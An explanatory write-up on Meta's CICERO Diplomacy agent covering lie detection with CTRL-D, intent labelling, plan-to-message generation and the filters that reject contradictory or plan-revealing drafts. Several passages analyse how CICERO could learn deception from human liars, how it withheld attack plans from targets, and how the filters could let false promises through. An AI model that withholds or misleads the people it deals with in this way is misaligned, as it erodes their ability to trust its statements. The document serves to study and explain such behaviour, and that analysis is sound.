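A classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on messages from games in which the players had marked their own lies, and tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, including 80 lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, a precision of 95%. It found only 19 of the 80 lies, a recall of 24%.

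Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, had the opposite problem. When Wongkamjan and colleagues asked it directly whether each message was deceptive, it found 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages. Fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies, even though it had received the orders CICERO's model predicted for the sender.

CTRL-D needs a specific proposal to evaluate. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal the program could translate into orders. False excuses and false claims of loyalty, for example, often mention no moves. When Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, recall rose to 30%.

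They then tried CTRL-D on a much larger collection of games from Meta. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared what the senders had promised with what they later ordered, and judged 73% of the flagged messages to be deceptive. This comparison identifies broken commitments, but some senders may have meant what they wrote and changed their minds afterwards.

The results suggest that CICERO's value function can help identify dishonest offers, even though Meta did not train it on messages or lies. It is less clear how much it helps, because the main comparison leaves out a version of the same classifier without the three scores, and some of CTRL-D's success may have come from the wording of the messages.

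## What is an intent, and how were human messages labelled with intents?

Once CICERO had planned a move, it needed a dialogue model that would write about that move. A model could learn how people write from recorded games, but these contained only messages and orders, so Meta's researchers had to label the messages with intents.

### What counts as an intent

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the actions that its sender and recipient will most likely take if no one sends another message after it. An intent runs from the current turn through the next movement turn. For a message from the fall of 1902, it covers the fall orders, any retreats, the units the players build in winter, and the orders for spring 1903.

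Meta (2022) gives an example in which CICERO plays France. If the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the dialogue model might generate a message asking whether England is willing to give that support this turn.

Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's authors, had already tried describing messages by their effect. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) studied a game in which two players divide up books, hats and balls. For each message, a model estimated what deal the players would reach if they stopped talking there. A second model learned to sort messages into 50 groups based on that deal and the reply that followed, so two differently worded offers with the same effect could be in the same group. The finished program chose a group before choosing the words. Against an opponent that wrote word by word, it earned 6.75 points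 on average, while a copy of that opponent earned 5.33.

Those groups were only numbers, whereas CICERO's intents were ordinary Diplomacy orders, which the planner could supply directly. Bakhtin and colleagues add that, as a result, the dialogue model mostly did not have to learn which moves were legal and sensible.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Under Meta's labelling, the intent of Germany's message would include the move to Sweden, even if Germany had planned to go to Denmark all along. An intent therefore does not show the sender's private purpose, as the everyday meaning of the word might suggest. It is not a promise either, because if England had only asked Germany to move to Sweden, the intent of that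 question would include the move before Germany had agreed to anything. It also does not record what either player believes, since it would stay the same if England doubted that Germany would go.

The labels depart slightly from the definition. A player who tells an obvious lie will most likely betray the recipient, so by the literal definition, the intent of the lie would be the betrayal. Meta's labelling procedure instead estimated what the two players would do if both were sincere and had reached an agreement.

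### What goes wrong with the orders people actually gave

Bakhtin and colleagues chose not to label messages with the orders that the sender and recipient gave at the end of the turn. Those labels would have been the easiest to use, since the recorded games already contained them, but the sender may have been lying, or later messages may have changed the sender's plans.

The damage comes from the way a dialogue model learns. Let y be a human message made up of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, x the information about the game and the conversation, and z the intent. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

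−Σ ln p(yₖ | x, z, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the next piece of the real message. The model therefore learns which words people tend to write when a given intent is part of the input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data contains 100 turns in which England attacks France. In 90 of them England has just promised peace, and in the other ten it has announced the attack. If the messages are labelled with the real orders, all 100 have the attack as their intent. The model learns that people planning an attack promise peace nine times out of ten. During a game, when the planner chose an attack, the dialogue model would usually write something friendly to the victim. CICERO would then deceive people regularly, although nobody had designed it to, because it had learned from people who lied.

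If each label instead matches the content of its message, the 90 promises are labelled with peace and only the ten announcements with the attack. When the model is given an attack as its intent, it writes about the attack, because every training message with that intent announced one. The lies remain in the training data as examples of how people write about peace.

The drawback of this solution is that the model has ten examples of an attack to learn from instead of 100. Bakhtin and colleagues found that when CICERO's plans were hostile, the dialogue model sometimes received intents unlike those in its training data, because people rarely tell an opponent the truth about an attack they are planning. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the CICERO team, also says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that the more truthful CICERO became, the more likely it was to reveal an attack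 to its target.

Goff also says that the language model had to overcome the "density of human lying in the training data". The 12 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used for their lie detector, in which players marked their own lies, give some idea of that density. Senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. Only 286 of these, or 1.7% of all messages, were lies about moves. The others included false excuses and feigned loyalty. Lies about moves are rare, but players presumably tell most of them when planning something hostile, and the 100 invented turns show how much harm they can do in those cases.

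Changes of plan cause a different error. If England offers to support another player's move and the two then agree on a different one, labelling the offer with their final orders pairs a message about the first move with the second. A model trained on many such examples would learn to rely less on the intent when writing messages, so its messages would follow the planner less closely.

### Finding the turns in which people kept their word

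Meta trained an intent annotation model to infer from a conversation which orders a message was about. It learned by predicting people's orders from their conversations, as the anchor model did. Unlike the anchor model, which had to allow for lies, it had to treat promises as sincere, so Meta removed turns from its training data in which the orders seemed to contradict the conversation.

Nobody had marked the lies in the webDiplomacy games, so Bakhtin and colleagues looked for turns after which someone would be likely to complain. They gave each turn a lie score:

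L = max Σ P(i sends m to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ)

The sum runs over a set of accusations m, such as "you lied to me last turn", and the maximum is over all pairs of players i and j. Dₜ is the conversation during the turn, and sₜ₊₁ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see what the others ordered. The probabilities came from a dialogue model without intents. It had learned from human games when people make such accusations, so it didn't need separate training to detect lies. A turn could score high even if the victim never complained, as long as people in that position usually would have.

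Meta removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset.

The score measures whether a player would feel deceived, which can differ from whether someone lied. A player who honestly changed plans without telling an ally might also be accused of lying. Mixing up the two cases does no harm here, because the changed orders do not match the conversation either. A lie that its victim would not notice, such as one about what a third player had said, would hardly raise the score.

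The 5% was a cut-off, not an estimate of how often people lied. If lies about moves made up 1.7% of messages, as in the 12 games, and were spread evenly, about 28% of turns with 20 messages would contain at least one. Lies probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the "truthful" subset almost certainly still contained some.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, write that Meta trained CICERO on this subset as one of its efforts to make CICERO honest. The supplementary materials describe the subset as training data for the annotation model, which did not run during games. Meta trained the dialogue model on the messages, including lies, from all the webDiplomacy games with dialogue, except for 20,563 messages that it set aside for validation. The subset could make CICERO more honest only indirectly, through the annotation model's labels, which taught the dialogue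 model to write about the plan it received. It had no effect on whether CICERO later changed that plan.

### Labelling one message

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, England asks France whether it wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France says no, because the army is moving to Holland. England then agrees to support it "in". To label England's opening question, Meta's procedure did the following:

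1. It cut off the conversation right after the question, so the annotation model did not receive France's refusal.
2. It added two invented messages, one from each player, with the words "I've entered those orders."
3. The annotation model predicted the orders that would follow: the English fleet supports Belgium, and the French army there holds.

England and France ended up agreeing on something else, but these orders are the right label because the question was about supporting the army where it stood. The message was only a question, so without the invented messages the model would have had to predict whether France would accept. If France was likely to refuse, the label might have left the offer out.

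England's last message gets a different label, in which the fleet supports the army's move from Belgium to Holland. The message names neither place, so the annotation model has to get both from the earlier conversation. Examples like this let the dialogue model learn to be as brief as people are when the context is clear.

The annotation model did not receive the orders for the turn it was labelling. If England had lied and sent its own fleet to Holland, the label would still be the support order, as long as the model made the same prediction.

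The model predicted the sender's and recipient's actions separately. It predicted the sender's actions from every message that player had written or received up to that moment, and the recipient's from only the messages between the two players. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the recipient's predicted actions to reflect coordination with the sender alone. A secret agreement between France and Germany would therefore not have changed France's predicted actions in the label on a message from England to France.

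The annotation model labelled the millions of messages that the dialogue model learned from with intents. People labelled intents only for a small test, though Vice describes CICERO's training data as labelled by people.

### How well did the labels match?

To test the annotation model, the researchers read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one reflected. They then checked how often the model's prediction contained those orders.

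| Annotation model | Predictions containing the right orders | Approximate number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% | 45 |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% | 25 |
| With the invented messages of agreement | 93% | 14 |
| Trained on the truthful subset | 97% | 6 |

Each row adds one change to the version above it. The largest gain came from starting with a model that had already learned how Diplomacy players write. Removing the suspicious turns added four percentage points, or about eight messages.

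With so few messages, the final figure is uncertain by a few points in either direction, and the people who labelled them had built the model. The scoring was also lenient. For the message "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the researchers labelled the message with only that order, and a prediction that contained it counted as correct whatever other orders it included for the recipient or the sender. The 97% therefore shows that the model usually found the moves a message was about, but not that the rest of the intent was right.

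Many messages also don't concern a move at all. For a 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators translate 8,878 pieces of Diplomacy conversation into a formal notation. About half (4,412) expressed no intended move, such as when a player asked for time to think about an idea. Of the rest, only 598 contained all the information needed to identify the moves. The others left out details such as the type of unit, its location, or what a player was agreeing to. Meta's test covered messages in which the researchers could find orders, so it doesn't show how accurate the labels were for messages without identifiable orders, which still received a full set of predicted actions.

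### Training the dialogue model on the labels

The dialogue model began as R2C2, a language model trained to restore damaged passages of internet text. Meta then trained it for 100,000 steps on 256 GPUs to predict the messages in the webDiplomacy games. For each message, the model received much the same input as the anchor model, plus the time since the last message and the intent from the annotation model.

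Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up message from Turkey to Austria in fall 1902. The intent lists nine orders for the current turn, five for Austria and four for Turkey, followed by a new Austrian unit in winter and both players' orders for the next spring. In one of the nine orders, Austria's fleet in Greece supports Turkey's fleet in moving from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea. In the message the model has to predict, Turkey asks for this support and explains that it cannot allow Italy in the Aegean.

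The message deals with two of the nine orders, Turkey's move and Austria's support for it. The intent doesn't mark which orders to mention, and it doesn't include Turkey's reason. The model has to learn which orders to mention and what reason to give from the way people write.

To check whether the model used the intents, Meta measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better. A version that received only the conversation had a perplexity of 8.02. Adding the board and other game information lowered this to 7.94, and adding the intents lowered it to 7.70. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, which are words or parts of words, so in a 30-token message the drop from 7.94 to 7.70 makes the real message about 2.5 times as probable.

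Some improvement was to be expected, because the annotation model received the message before labelling it, so the label carried information about the words the dialogue model had to predict. The result shows that the labels were informative and that the dialogue model used them. It is weaker evidence about live games, where the planner produces the intent before any message exists.

Replacing the annotated intent with the planner's made the model controllable. Meta also used the player rating this way. The model learned from players at all five levels, but during games it always received a rating of 5 so that it would write like a strong player.

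Meta also used the labels to train the imitation intent model.

### Richer intents that Meta rejected

Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also set a message's tone, cover the actions of third players, or specify which planned actions to discuss. In the Turkish example, such an intent could have specified a firm request about the Ionian Sea and nothing else. They rejected these options because richer intents are harder to label, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to require messages that the dialogue model has not learned to write.

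Labelling has become easier since then. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used language models to label messages for eight tactics, including rapport, reassurance, reasoning and sharing information about other players. They compared the results with three experts' labels for 128 messages and found moderate agreement on average. Apologies and compliments were easy to recognise, but personal thoughts were difficult. The experts' agreement with one another averaged only 0.678, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so there is no fully reliable standard for training or testing such labels.

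Li and colleagues then labelled messages from webDiplomacy, the same source that Meta had used. Players who built more rapport in a given year tended to gain more supply centres (a correlation of 0.20), as did players who discussed moves more (0.24). Rapport may not have caused the gains, since a player with a willing ally has both more to gain and more reason to be friendly. Still, the similar correlations suggest that CICERO's intents left out a part of negotiation that may matter about as much as discussing moves.

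CICERO's planner compared only actions, so it could not have chosen a message's tone even with better labels. To do that, it would have needed to estimate how a warm or a stern version of the same proposal would affect the recipient, perhaps several turns later.

Richer intents also allow more combinations, some of which may be rare in the training data. The recorded games may contain many friendly messages and many messages about a third player's attack, but very few friendly messages about a third player's attack that mention only one of the sender's five units. If the planner chose that combination, the dialogue model would have had few examples to learn from, and its message might fail to reflect part of the intent or make no sense.

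With intents limited to moves, the planner could make CICERO propose a particular move to Italy, but could not make it ask Italy a question, explain the reason for the move or offer a lasting alliance. CICERO often did these things anyway, because people do them in their messages, but the plan did not determine what it asked, explained or offered.

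## How did CICERO turn a plan into a message?

Before CICERO wrote to another player, its planner chose one action for CICERO and predicted a policy for the recipient. An intent contains a single action for each of them, so CICERO copied its own planned action into the intent and used a separate rule to choose the recipient's.

### Why CICERO wrote about its real plan

CICERO's part of the intent was the action it would have played if the turn had ended at that moment. Bakhtin and colleagues used this real plan because they wanted CICERO to be as honest and as able to coordinate as possible. Meta could instead have had the planner search for the most profitable thing to say, such as that CICERO would retreat when it was not going to, and had the dialogue model write about that.

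The planner chose a single action for CICERO instead of a policy. Brown and colleagues say this was to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behaviour. If a policy had given a 60% probability to moving into Bohemia and 40% to holding, CICERO might have drawn the move when it wrote to Italy and the hold when it gave its orders, even though nothing had happened in between.

Bakhtin and colleagues name two drawbacks of using the real plan. A message could reveal the plan to the wrong person, for instance by telling a player which of their territories CICERO was about to attack. Hostile plans were also unusual inputs for the dialogue model, because few training messages announced an attack. Meta accepted both drawbacks and relied on filters to catch the worst messages.

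Noam Brown, who helped build CICERO, wrote on Reddit as MetaAI_Official that CICERO "always inputs the action it actually intends to take" but might withhold details from a player it had decided to attack. It could leave them out because a message usually mentions only one or two of the orders in the intent.

### Predicting what people would talk about

CICERO chose the recipient's action using the imitation intent model alongside the planner. Meta trained this model on the labelled webDiplomacy messages to predict each message's intent from the board and the conversation up to that point.

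The anchor model predicted what players would do at the end of the turn, whereas the imitation intent model predicted which actions they would talk about. The two predictions differ when players hide their plans. If players in England's position usually attack France after promising peace, the anchor model should assign a high probability to the attack, and the imitation intent model should assign a high probability to peace.

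Brown and colleagues use a formula to show how intents fit into ordinary imitation. If x is the board and conversation, z an intent and y a message, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x),

where the sum runs over all possible intents. The imitation intent model supplies P(z | x), and the dialogue model supplies P(y | x, z). An agent that draws an intent from the first and passes it to the second will write what people would write.

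Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of messages in England's position are about peace and 10% are about an attack. People send a particular truce offer 20% of the time when their intent is peace and almost never when it is an attack. An agent that imitates people will write that offer about 18% of the time, whatever it is about to do. CICERO kept the dialogue model but had the planner set England's part of the intent z. If the planner chose the attack, the truce offer became very unlikely.

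### Choosing a move for the recipient

CICERO considered an action for the recipient only if its probability was at least a tenth of the highest probability for any action, both in the planner's prediction and under the imitation intent model. Among those actions, it chose the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that it played its own planned action.

Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and plans to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia. CICERO is about to write to Italy, which has an army in neighboring Tyrolia. All the numbers in this example are invented.

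| Italy's army in Tyrolia | Planner's prediction | Imitation intent model | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 80% | 55% | 0.17 |
| Supports Vienna to Bohemia | 16% | 30% | 0.19 |
| Attacks Munich | 4% | 15% | 0.22 |

The planner's top probability is 80%, so an action needs at least 8% to pass the planner's test, and it needs 5.5% under the imitation intent model. An Italian attack on Munich would help CICERO most, and people might well talk about it, but it fails the planner's test with only 4%. Of the two remaining actions, holding and supporting, supporting is better for CICERO. It therefore goes into the intent, and the dialogue model will probably produce a message asking Italy for support into Bohemia.

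CICERO predicts that Italy is five times as likely to hold as to give this support. The intent therefore combines a plan for CICERO's own moves with a proposal for the recipient's. After CICERO sends the request, the anchor model may assign Italian support a higher probability.

The planner's test kept out proposals that the recipient would almost certainly reject. The other test kept out moves that people would not discuss at that point, which the dialogue model might have handled badly. If the imitation intent model had given the support only 4%, CICERO would have written to Italy about holding. CICERO's own action did not have to pass this test, so a hostile plan could still give the dialogue model an unusual intent.

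When no action passed both tests, CICERO used the imitation intent model's most likely action for the recipient, so the proposal was what a person would probably have talked about.

CICERO also chose its own action before the recipient's, and did not go back to look for the best pair. Suppose moving to Bohemia had been worthwhile only with Italian support. With the chance of support at 16%, the planner might have chosen another move, and CICERO would then have had no reason to ask for support. The planner reduced this limitation by modelling Austria and Italy together beforehand. If the support helped both players, its probability could be fairly high before either of them mentioned it.

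### Was the proposal good for the recipient?

Meta's public page on CICERO describes its plans as "often" mutually beneficial. On Reddit, ClayStep noted that CICERO had suggested good moves to a human player. A CICERO researcher replied through the MetaAI_Official account that the planner had found these moves to be good for that player before passing them on in the intent.

The selection rule only partly guaranteed that a proposed action was good for the recipient. An action could also pass the planner's test because people often played it after similar conversations, and the rule did not compare how much the recipient would gain from each candidate. In the earlier invented example, moving to Norway would earn England ten percentage points more of the final score than moving to Belgium. The planner still gave Belgium a probability of 30%, against 69% for Norway, which is easily enough for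 Belgium to pass the test. CICERO, playing Russia, could therefore propose Belgium to England if people would also talk about that move at that point.

In a game that Meta describes, CICERO plays Austria and is allied with Italy against Turkey. It suggests that Italy move its army from Venice to Piedmont. Meta explains that this would help Italy hold off France and make Austria safer, because an army in Venice can move straight into the Austrian centre of Trieste. Italy then offers to support CICERO into the Aegean Sea. CICERO instead asks Italy to move to the Eastern Mediterranean, which commits Italy more deeply to the war and leaves Austria less exposed. Italy agrees to both moves.

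Both suggestions gave Italy something, and both suited Austria. These explanations are Meta's reading of the game, since the planner only compared expected scores.

### Later turns and new messages

The imitation intent model, not the planner, chose the part of the intent that covered later turns. CICERO gave the model the two actions for the current turn, and the model filled in the rest with the most likely continuation at each step. Brown and colleagues did this to save time, and thought careful planning mattered less here because so much could change before the next turn. So when CICERO wrote about the following spring, it wrote about what people in its position would probably discuss.

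CICERO normally recomputed its intents after every message, but in the blitz league it took two shortcuts. If it sent several messages without receiving any, it could reuse the intents it had stored. And while it was preparing a message to one player, only a new message from that player could interrupt it. Without this rule, CICERO might never have sent a message, because new ones might have arrived faster than it could answer them. But a message to France might not take account of what Italy had just written.

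### Deciding whether to write

CICERO used a separate model, the message scheduler, to decide whether to write to each player. Meta trained it on human games to predict how long a person would wait before sending the next message, or whether they would send one at all.

Copying how often people send messages would have made CICERO too quiet, because the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The scheduler also did not receive CICERO's intents, so it could miss conversations that CICERO's plan called for but that the board and earlier messages did not suggest.

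Meta therefore added two rules. In the first two game years, CICERO tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player it would cooperate with under the initial intent, meaning one would support or convoy the other's unit or both would attack the same opponent. In the games against people, this second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of the later turns but accounted for less than about 16% of the later messages, so the scheduler or an incoming message had usually already given CICERO a reason to write.

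The scheduler's predicted waiting times were unreliable because the recorded games did not show when turns began or ended. The scheduler often timed messages too close to the deadline, or even after it. CICERO ignored the predicted times and sent each message after 15 seconds, or as soon as it finished planning and writing if that took longer.

### From intent to words

The dialogue model wrote a message one piece at a time. At each step, it kept the smallest group of likely next pieces whose probabilities added up to at least 90%, and drew one at random. If the four possible next pieces had probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%, it would drop the last and choose among the others with probabilities of about 54%, 33% and 13%. This method, called nucleus sampling, avoids very unlikely pieces but can still produce different messages from the same intent, which gave the filters several candidates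 to check.

The first message of a game was a problem because no earlier conversation set the style, and the recorded games contained both good and bad writing. Expert players therefore wrote example opening messages. Before CICERO wrote its first message, Meta's program inserted two of these into the conversation record, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. The dialogue model then imitated their style, while the intent still determined which moves the message was about. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the message written with these examples 73% of the time.

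### Three plans for England

Bakhtin and colleagues show how the intent affects messages by giving CICERO three different plans in the same position. CICERO plays England, and its dialogue model writes to France, Germany and Russia under each plan.

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and a need for help into Denmark next year |
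| Convoy an army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, keeping Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Says Germany should get three new units unless France blocks it | Asks the same question about Norway |

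The messages to France follow the plan closely. England asks for help when it wants Belgium for itself and offers help when it wants France to have Belgium.

The messages to Russia are less revealing. They are identical under the second and third plans, although only the second is an attack on Russia. The question about Norway fits both plans because England sends an army there in either case. England mentions the Barents Sea to Germany but not to Russia. This is the kind of withholding that Brown described on Reddit, and the message to Russia contains nothing false.

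The message to Germany under the third plan is harder to call honest. Denmark, Holland and Belgium are the unclaimed centres closest to Germany, so a prediction of three new units would normally include Belgium, which England plans to help France take. The message doesn't include England's own orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe all the messages as consistent with the intended actions. But a German player who read this one could reasonably expect to gain Belgium.

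The request for help moving into Denmark shows the effect of leaving later turns unplanned. England asks Russia for help against Germany next year while asking Germany for support this turn. If the dialogue model took Denmark from the intent at all, it took it from the part that the imitation intent model had filled in.

### How experts rated the messages

These examples show that changing the intent can change the message, but Bakhtin and colleagues chose them as illustrations. For a broader test, they compared messages from the three dialogue models whose perplexity they had measured, using 126 situations. The first model was the plain language model that received only the conversation. Two expert players judged whether each message fitted the agent's plan, fitted the state of the game, and was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

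| Dialogue model | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the state | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| With game state added | 83% | 84% | 29% |
| With intents added | 93% | 87% | 37% |

Adding intents reduced messages that did not fit the plan from 21 to 9 out of 126. If the two sets of ratings are treated as separate samples, this difference of about 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be chance. The gains in consistency with the state (3 points, with a standard error of about 4) and in quality (8 points, with a standard error of about 6) are less certain. Most of the improvement in describing the board came from including it in the model's input.

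The plain language model's 76% is surprisingly high, given that it received neither the plan nor the board. A message that mentions no moves is unlikely to contradict a plan. CICERO's planner also often chose moves that people commonly play, so a model that imitates people would sometimes produce messages that matched them. This high baseline limited how much intents could improve the score, and some of the messages counted as consistent may have contained little about the plan.

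The two raters were among the paper's authors. They knew that models had written all the messages but not which model wrote each one, so they could not deliberately favour CICERO's. They had also picked the situations, from human games set aside for testing, because they found them interesting. The percentages may be different on ordinary turns.

Meta did not test the weaker dialogue models against people. Emily Dinan, another of CICERO's authors, said on Reddit that players would probably have become frustrated with such a model, stopped cooperating with it and soon recognised it as an AI. The ratings therefore show that intents made individual messages fit the plan better, but not how much this mattered to human opponents.

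The raters judged the messages before any filtering. Even with intents, about one message in 14 did not fit the plan. CICERO sent roughly 130 messages a game, so at that rate about nine of them would not have fit the plan without filtering.

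## How were messages that contradicted the plan or gave it away filtered out?

CICERO checked every draft from the dialogue model and rejected more than half. Some drafts made no sense. Others contradicted the intent, even though the dialogue model had received it, and a few described the intent so accurately that they would have warned a player of an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues built separate filters for these three problems.

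One bad message could lose CICERO an ally. An incoherent message also made further incoherent ones more likely, because the dialogue model imitated the style of its earlier messages.

### Checking a message against the plan

The intent-correspondence filter tests whether a draft message makes CICERO's planned action look less likely. A model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation calculates the probability of CICERO's planned action for the current turn, first from the conversation so far and then with the draft added at the end. If the draft lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point, CICERO rejects it.

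Suppose CICERO is playing England and plans to move its fleet from the English Channel into Brest, a French supply centre. The numbers here are invented. Before CICERO writes to France, the model gives this move a probability of 20%. A draft saying that the fleet is leaving for the North Sea lowers the probability to 3%, so CICERO rejects it. A draft announcing the attack raises it to 70% and passes. A remark about Italy leaves it at 20% and also passes.

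The same test can catch a message that contradicts the plan without mentioning any moves. If France has just asked England to leave the Channel, a draft reply that only says "sounds good" makes England's planned attack on Brest look less likely.

The filter checks only CICERO's own action for the current turn, not the recipient's part of the intent or anything planned for later turns. A draft could therefore suggest that France make a different move from the one the planner had chosen for it, or make a promise about next spring that did not match the intent, and still pass.

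The filter protects unusual plans less. If the planned action's probability starts below 0.5%, it cannot fall by more than half a percentage point, so the filter cannot reject any draft. This could easily happen to a player with many units, since the probability is for the whole set of orders rather than a single move.

The filter may also have trouble with hostile plans. Meta did not use the intent annotation model during games, so the predictions presumably came from the anchor model, which had learned from liars as well as honest players. If players often promise peace before attacking, such a promise might barely lower the predicted probability of an attack, and the false promise would pass the filter.

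### What 20 mismatches can show

To set the threshold, Bakhtin and colleagues used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent had played against people. Annotators found that 20 of these messages did not match their intents. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 65% of the mismatches and also rejected 24% of the other messages. In approximate numbers, that gives:

| | Rejected | Passed |
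|---|---|---|
| Did not match the intent | 13 | 7 |
| Other messages | 238 | 755 |

The filter rejected about 18 acceptable messages for every mismatch it caught. These false rejections were tolerable because the dialogue model could write another draft, whereas CICERO could not take back a message it had sent.

Seven of the mismatches, about a third, would still have reached another player. Because the filter also removed many acceptable messages, the share of mismatches fell only from 2.0% before filtering to 0.9% among the messages that passed. In a game with 130 messages, that means about one mismatch instead of two or three.

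The number could have been higher in practice, because expert raters found a mismatch in about one in 14 unfiltered messages. At that rate, the same filter would let through four or five mismatches a game, although the other filters would have caught some of these.

Bakhtin and colleagues also report an area under the curve (AUC) of 78% for the filter, a measure that doesn't depend on a particular threshold. In a random pair of one mismatched message and one that isn't, the mismatched message causes the larger fall in probability 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

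The filter caught 13 of the 20 cases, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Meta's researchers also chose the threshold using these same messages, which tends to make a filter look better than it will be on new ones. Only seven messages got through, too few to show which kinds of contradiction the filter tends to miss.

A Diplomacy expert then reviewed the filter's decisions in five games that CICERO played against itself. Most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but the expert considered the bad ones poor dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the conversation was better without them. The expert found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped CICERO.

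In the games against people, the filter rejected 18.78% of the messages that the dialogue model generated. Nobody has published how many of those were real mismatches.

### Sixteen classifiers for nonsense

Most rejections came from a group of 16 classifiers that looked for messages that made no sense. Meta trained each one to tell real human messages from damaged versions. To make the damaged versions, its researchers used several methods:

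- They replaced the name of a country or region with another, such as Paris with Picardy.
- They removed up to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a sensible reply no longer followed from anything.
- They blanked out half the words in a message and had a model fill the gaps without any information about the game.
- They had a model with very little context write whole messages, or complete explanations that began with phrases such as "because".

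Some classifiers focused on numbers or on words like "can't", because the dialogue model often miscounted units and territories and made mistakes with negation. Twelve of the 16 classifiers received the intent as input, so they could also catch some messages that contradicted the plan.

CICERO rejected a draft message if any classifier's nonsense score for it exceeded that classifier's threshold. Meta's researchers tuned the thresholds on 1,448 messages from development games, of which experts had labelled 348 as nonsense. Together, the classifiers caught 90.2% of the nonsense but flagged 63.19% of all the messages, which means they also rejected about 55% of the sensible ones. On a separate set of 362 messages, they caught 83% of the nonsense.

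In the games against people, the classifiers rejected about 53% of drafts. If the intent-correspondence filter rejected drafts independently of the classifiers, about 38% of drafts would have passed both.

Filtering this heavily could have favoured short, vague messages, because a detailed plan has more room for mistakes than a reply such as "ok". Such messages are of little use to an ally who needs exact orders.

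Bakhtin and colleagues checked whether filtering made messages shorter or less detailed by measuring their length and how often they mentioned things like units, places and numbers. The final group of classifiers reduced the median length by 7.3%. Among messages of at least 30 characters, the reduction was only 1.7%, so most of the effect came from very short messages. Classifiers trained on the fill-in-the-gap messages mostly left length and detail unchanged. A simpler method, which rejected any message containing a word the dialogue model considered unlikely, reduced both.

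These measures show that CICERO could still write long, specific messages, but they don't show whether it lost unusual ideas or complex proposals of the same length. To avoid dull messages, Meta also had CICERO reject any draft of fewer than 20 characters if it would be the first message to that player in the turn, or if the last one had been just as short. This rule applied to 10% of 1,330 drafts sampled from live games.

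### Messages that gave the plan away

A message that made sense and matched the plan could still be a serious mistake to send. In *Strategic Games*, a Stanford CS25 lecture, Noam Brown described a message from early testing in which the agent, playing England, told France that it had hostile intentions and that France must be wiped from the board, and then asked for a croissant. The dialogue model had received England's whole plan, including the attack.

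Brown said the team wanted CICERO to send something blander in such cases, or nothing at all, but not necessarily "an outright lie". They built the value filter to do this. It estimates how the recipient would respond to each possible message and how well CICERO's plan would then work:

1. The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, CICERO adds the message to the conversation and computes a new anchor policy.
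3. It runs DiL-piKL again for itself and the recipient, which gives a new prediction of the recipient's orders.
4. It calculates the expected score of its own planned action against that prediction.

CICERO keeps its own action fixed throughout. The recipient's predicted policy can change with the message, but it does not depend on the exact orders CICERO has chosen, because a real player would not know them.

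In the earlier example of the attack on Brest, England's expected score might be 0.20 if France leaves Brest undefended and 0.15 if France defends it. If France defends Brest 30% of the time after England makes a remark about Italy, the plan's expected score is 0.185. If France defends it 80% of the time after England announces the attack, the expected score falls to 0.160.

The filter acts only when the choice of message seems to matter, meaning that the expected scores of the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. The second condition has an effect only when CICERO's expected score is below about 0.07, since a tenth of such a score is less than 0.007. In the example, the difference of 0.025 is large enough, so CICERO drops the three lowest-scoring candidates and picks one of the other five at random.

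Bakhtin and colleagues set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much, so CICERO did not always send the highest-scoring message.

Because the filter is cautious, it can miss messages that give away the plan. If four of the eight candidates reveal the attack, one of them gets through and has a one in five chance of being the message CICERO picks. If all eight reveal it equally clearly, their scores will be almost the same and the filter will remove none of them.

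It also limits how often the filter can make a difference. A random choice from all eight candidates would pick one of the worst three 37.5% of the time. Because the filter acts in 15% of cases, it would change the kind of message CICERO sent about 6% of the time, or around seven times in a game with 130 messages.

To test the filter, Meta asked Diplomacy experts to compare an accepted message with a rejected one in 127 situations where the filter would act. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, which is statistically significantly higher than the 50% expected by chance.

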